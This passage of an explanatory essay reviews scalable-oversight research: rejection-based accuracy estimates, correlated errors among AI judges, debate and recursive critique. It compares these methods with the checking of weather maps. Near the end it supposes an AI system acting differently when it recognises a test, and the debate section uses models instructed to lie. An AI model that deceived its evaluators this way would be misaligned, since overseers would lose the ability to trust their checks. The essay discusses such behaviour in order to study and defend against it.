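They then divided each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Models improved most on neighbouring levels and less on distant ones, where some did worse than before training. On one set of difficult multiple-choice questions, a model trained on the easiest level did well on nearby levels, but its performance dropped quickly in the harder half.

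Other studies are more encouraging. According to Kordi and colleagues, Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that training on easy data worked almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes training models on 802 small graph problems and testing them on larger ones. Every training method helped with the larger problems except plain supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. Kordi and colleagues used only plain supervised fine-tuning, so the results are compatible. The models in both studies were small by current standards.

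Overseers face a further difficulty that evaluators of weather maps do not. A kilometre is the same length for the model and the evaluator, but a question that is hard for people may not be hard for a language model. Kordi and colleagues compared their difficulty estimates with human measures, such as the number of steps in a solution. The rank correlation was 0.49 for one set of maths problems and −0.08 for another. An overseer could therefore test a model on problems that are harder and harder for people without making them any harder for the model.

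### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some tasks require more kinds of expertise than any one person has. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure the heart is not the problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy using only judgments that rule out an answer.

Suppose each question has $K$ options, and an expert rejects one of the $K-1$ wrong options at random. A model with accuracy $A$ avoids the rejected option if it is right, or if it is wrong but chose a different wrong option. It therefore avoids the rejected option with probability

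$$q = A + (1-A)\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}.$$

Solving for the accuracy gives

$$A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2).$$

With four options, a model that avoids the rejected option 90% of the time has an accuracy of $3\times0.9-2=70\%$. Making this estimate doesn't require anyone to know the right answer to any of the questions.

The method needs more labels because a rejection contains less information than a full answer. With $K$ options and a model accuracy of $A$, an evaluator needs $1+(K-2)/A$ rejections to match the precision of one full answer. That is almost four rejections with four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy. Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical abstracts, where they estimated a model's accuracy at 68.8% from rejections and 70.4% from full answers. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimate from rejections had a standard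 deviation of 16 percentage points, compared with 7 for full answers. No experts took part in these tests, and the researchers generated the rejections from the known answers.

Like readings from scattered weather stations, experts' rejections of wrong options can show how accurate a model is on average. They cannot confirm a particular answer, just as a station cannot confirm the wind on the next ridge. Which options the experts reject matters as much as where the stations are. If a model's mistakes are always the most tempting wrong option and experts reject only the obviously wrong ones, the model never chooses a rejected option, so its estimated accuracy is 100%. Yin and colleagues prevent this by choosing the expert at random for each question.

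The formula also amplifies the experts' mistakes. Suppose the model is perfect, but 2% of the rejections are wrong. With four options the estimated accuracy is 94%, and with 16 options it is 70%.

### When judges agree

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that when two judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but when they agree, we can't tell by logic alone whether both are right or both are wrong.

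Disagreement between judges can even put an upper limit on how accurate they all are. In the paper's example, two graders each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers. The first chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times, while the second chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. A grader cannot be right about a category more often than they chose it. If both graders were right about more than two thirds of the cases that truly belong in each category, there could be at most 5 true wins for A, 14 for B and 4 ties. That accounts for only 23 of the 25 cases, so at least one grader must be right about two thirds or fewer of the cases in some category. Corrada-Emmanuel puts the limit at 46% instead of two thirds, but the totals don't support this, because both graders could reach two thirds in every category if there were 6 wins for A, 15 for B and 4 ties.

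With three judges and independent errors, one can go further and calculate each judge's accuracy. For yes-or-no questions, let $a_{ij}$ be how often judges $i$ and $j$ agree minus how often they disagree. If $p_1$ is the first judge's accuracy, then

$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{a_{12}\,a_{13}}{a_{23}},$$

which has the same form as triple collocation. Judges with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% have $a_{12}=0.48$, $a_{13}=0.32$ and $a_{23}=0.24$. The formula gives 0.64, so $p_1$ is correctly 90%. Now replace the second judge with a copy of the first. The first judge and the copy both appear to be 100% accurate, while the estimate for the independent third judge falls from 70% to 66%.

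AI judges are not exact copies of one another, but they share many errors. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation $\rho$ between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts a panel of $k$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

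For this panel, the result is 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible, because the answer key is the majority opinion of 100 people who often disagreed.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on 400 pairs of chatbot responses with known preferences.

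| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| These three, three Gemini models and the five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges come from different companies, yet they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using judges from several companies did not make errors more independent in general, since the correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among Gemini models. Adding weaker judges did make errors more independent, but the larger panel's majority was slightly less accurate than that of the best three. On a second dataset, where the strong models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate, at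 71.3% compared with 68.0%. More independent judges are therefore worth adding only if they are not too much less accurate.

### Judging arguments instead of answers

Debate is meant to help a judge who can't find the mistakes alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the judge decides which is more convincing. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for its weak points.

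Sudhir and colleagues argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong measure of success. A judge who believes everything would look excellent as long as the model happens to be truthful. In their trial runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time. They therefore have the same AI system argue once for the right answer and once for a wrong one, and compare how much the judge believes it each time. With the scoring rule in their experiments, the result is

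$$2\,(p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{false}}),$$

where each $p$ is the judge's probability for the answer that the system defended. The gullible judge scores 0. The measure works like the stranger test for brain scans, because it subtracts the agreement that would have occurred anyway.

The experiment used 100 grade-school maths problems and a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. The table gives half the score, which is the advantage of truth over falsehood in percentage points.

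| Method | Advantage of the truth |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 68–71 |
| Judge alone, without arguments | 62 |
| One argument, no questions | 61 |
| One argument, and the judge may ask questions | 14–18 |

Letting the judge question a single advisor made things much worse, apparently because the advisor could persuade the judge to accept wrong answers. Debate helped, but only by 6–9 points over no argument. The truth also had a larger advantage when the debaters were more persuasive. These results depend on models that lie when instructed to, and Sudhir and colleagues warn that this role-play may not represent a system that deceives on its own.

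Another approach is to have people judge critiques of the work, or critiques of those critiques. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with difficult school maths problems. Participants solved 44% of the problems on their own. They chose the right solution 69% of the time when judging pairs of answers from a stronger AI model, 70% when judging the model's critiques of those answers, and 66% when judging critiques of the critiques. The test had only 64 questions, so each figure has a standard error of about 6 points, which is too large to distinguish the three judging methods. The AI's own answers were right 63% of the time, so the evidence that people added anything is also weak.

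In a test without AI that compared methods at about equal effort, people who judged critiques of critiques of critiques got 67% of English reading questions right. A majority vote among seven separate answers was right 57% of the time, and a majority vote among ordinary critiques was right 63% of the time. Most of the gain over separate answers therefore came from the first round of criticism.

### Where the comparison breaks down

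Some AI work can be checked completely. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can verify every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended conjecture, but that is a much smaller task than checking the proof. No test of a 100 m wind map is nearly as complete, because much of the map lies between weather stations. Most other AI work can't be checked completely either. For example, nobody can write down in a formal language what makes legal advice good. Ordinary software lies in between, since a test suite only samples a program's behaviour, while a proof that the program meets a formal specification covers all of it.

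Disagreements with the reference are also easier to settle in physics than in rain estimation. If the answer key to a physics problem contains a mistake, a model that calculates correctly loses marks. Networks that estimate African rain from satellite data face a similar problem when their reference underestimates storms. Two physicists can compare the two calculations and find the line where one goes wrong, but a rain map has no derivation to check. Rechecking only the mismatches introduces a bias, since an answer that repeats a mistake in the key stays marked as right.

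A downscaler produces the same map whether or not there is a wind gauge on the ridge, but an AI system might work differently when it recognises a test. Yin and colleagues caution that such strategic behaviour can give overseers a false sense of safety. Sampled checks can be used to estimate the quality of the remaining work only if the checked work is representative of it. Random selection is enough to ensure this for a wind map, but not for a system whose effort depends on what it thinks the task is.

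### Practices that carry over

The most useful practice to borrow is testing the checker on cases with known answers. Khole and colleagues tested their correlation this way, using brain scans whose finest scale they had set. An overseer can similarly plant errors in correct work and count how many the judge finds. If the judge finds all of 100 planted errors, it could still be missing up to about 3% of errors of that kind. The planted errors need to resemble real ones. The detector for false detail in brain scans did better on manufactured examples than on the ordinary output of restoration models.

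Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure shared errors and choose a voting rule before applying it to new data. When they tried this selection with 100 labelled examples on each of eight datasets, it chose a plain majority vote every time, so the trusted examples served to rule out more complicated methods.

Control comparisons are useful for overseeing AI too. A judge who approves 95% of correct answers is unreliable if the same judge also approves 90% of incorrect ones. For a panel of judges, the natural control is its best member, just as interpolation is for a downscaler. On one of Kohli's datasets, the nine-model panel was right 77.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right 84.2% of the time.

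Finally, evaluators can state a scale beyond which they claim nothing, much as Shah and colleagues cautioned that their station pairs do not establish a resolution of 100 m. For an AI system, they would report the longest tasks on which someone checked the results completely, and make no claim about longer ones. A limit in hours of human work would be easy to understand, but human effort is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model, so evaluators should also list the kinds of task they checked.
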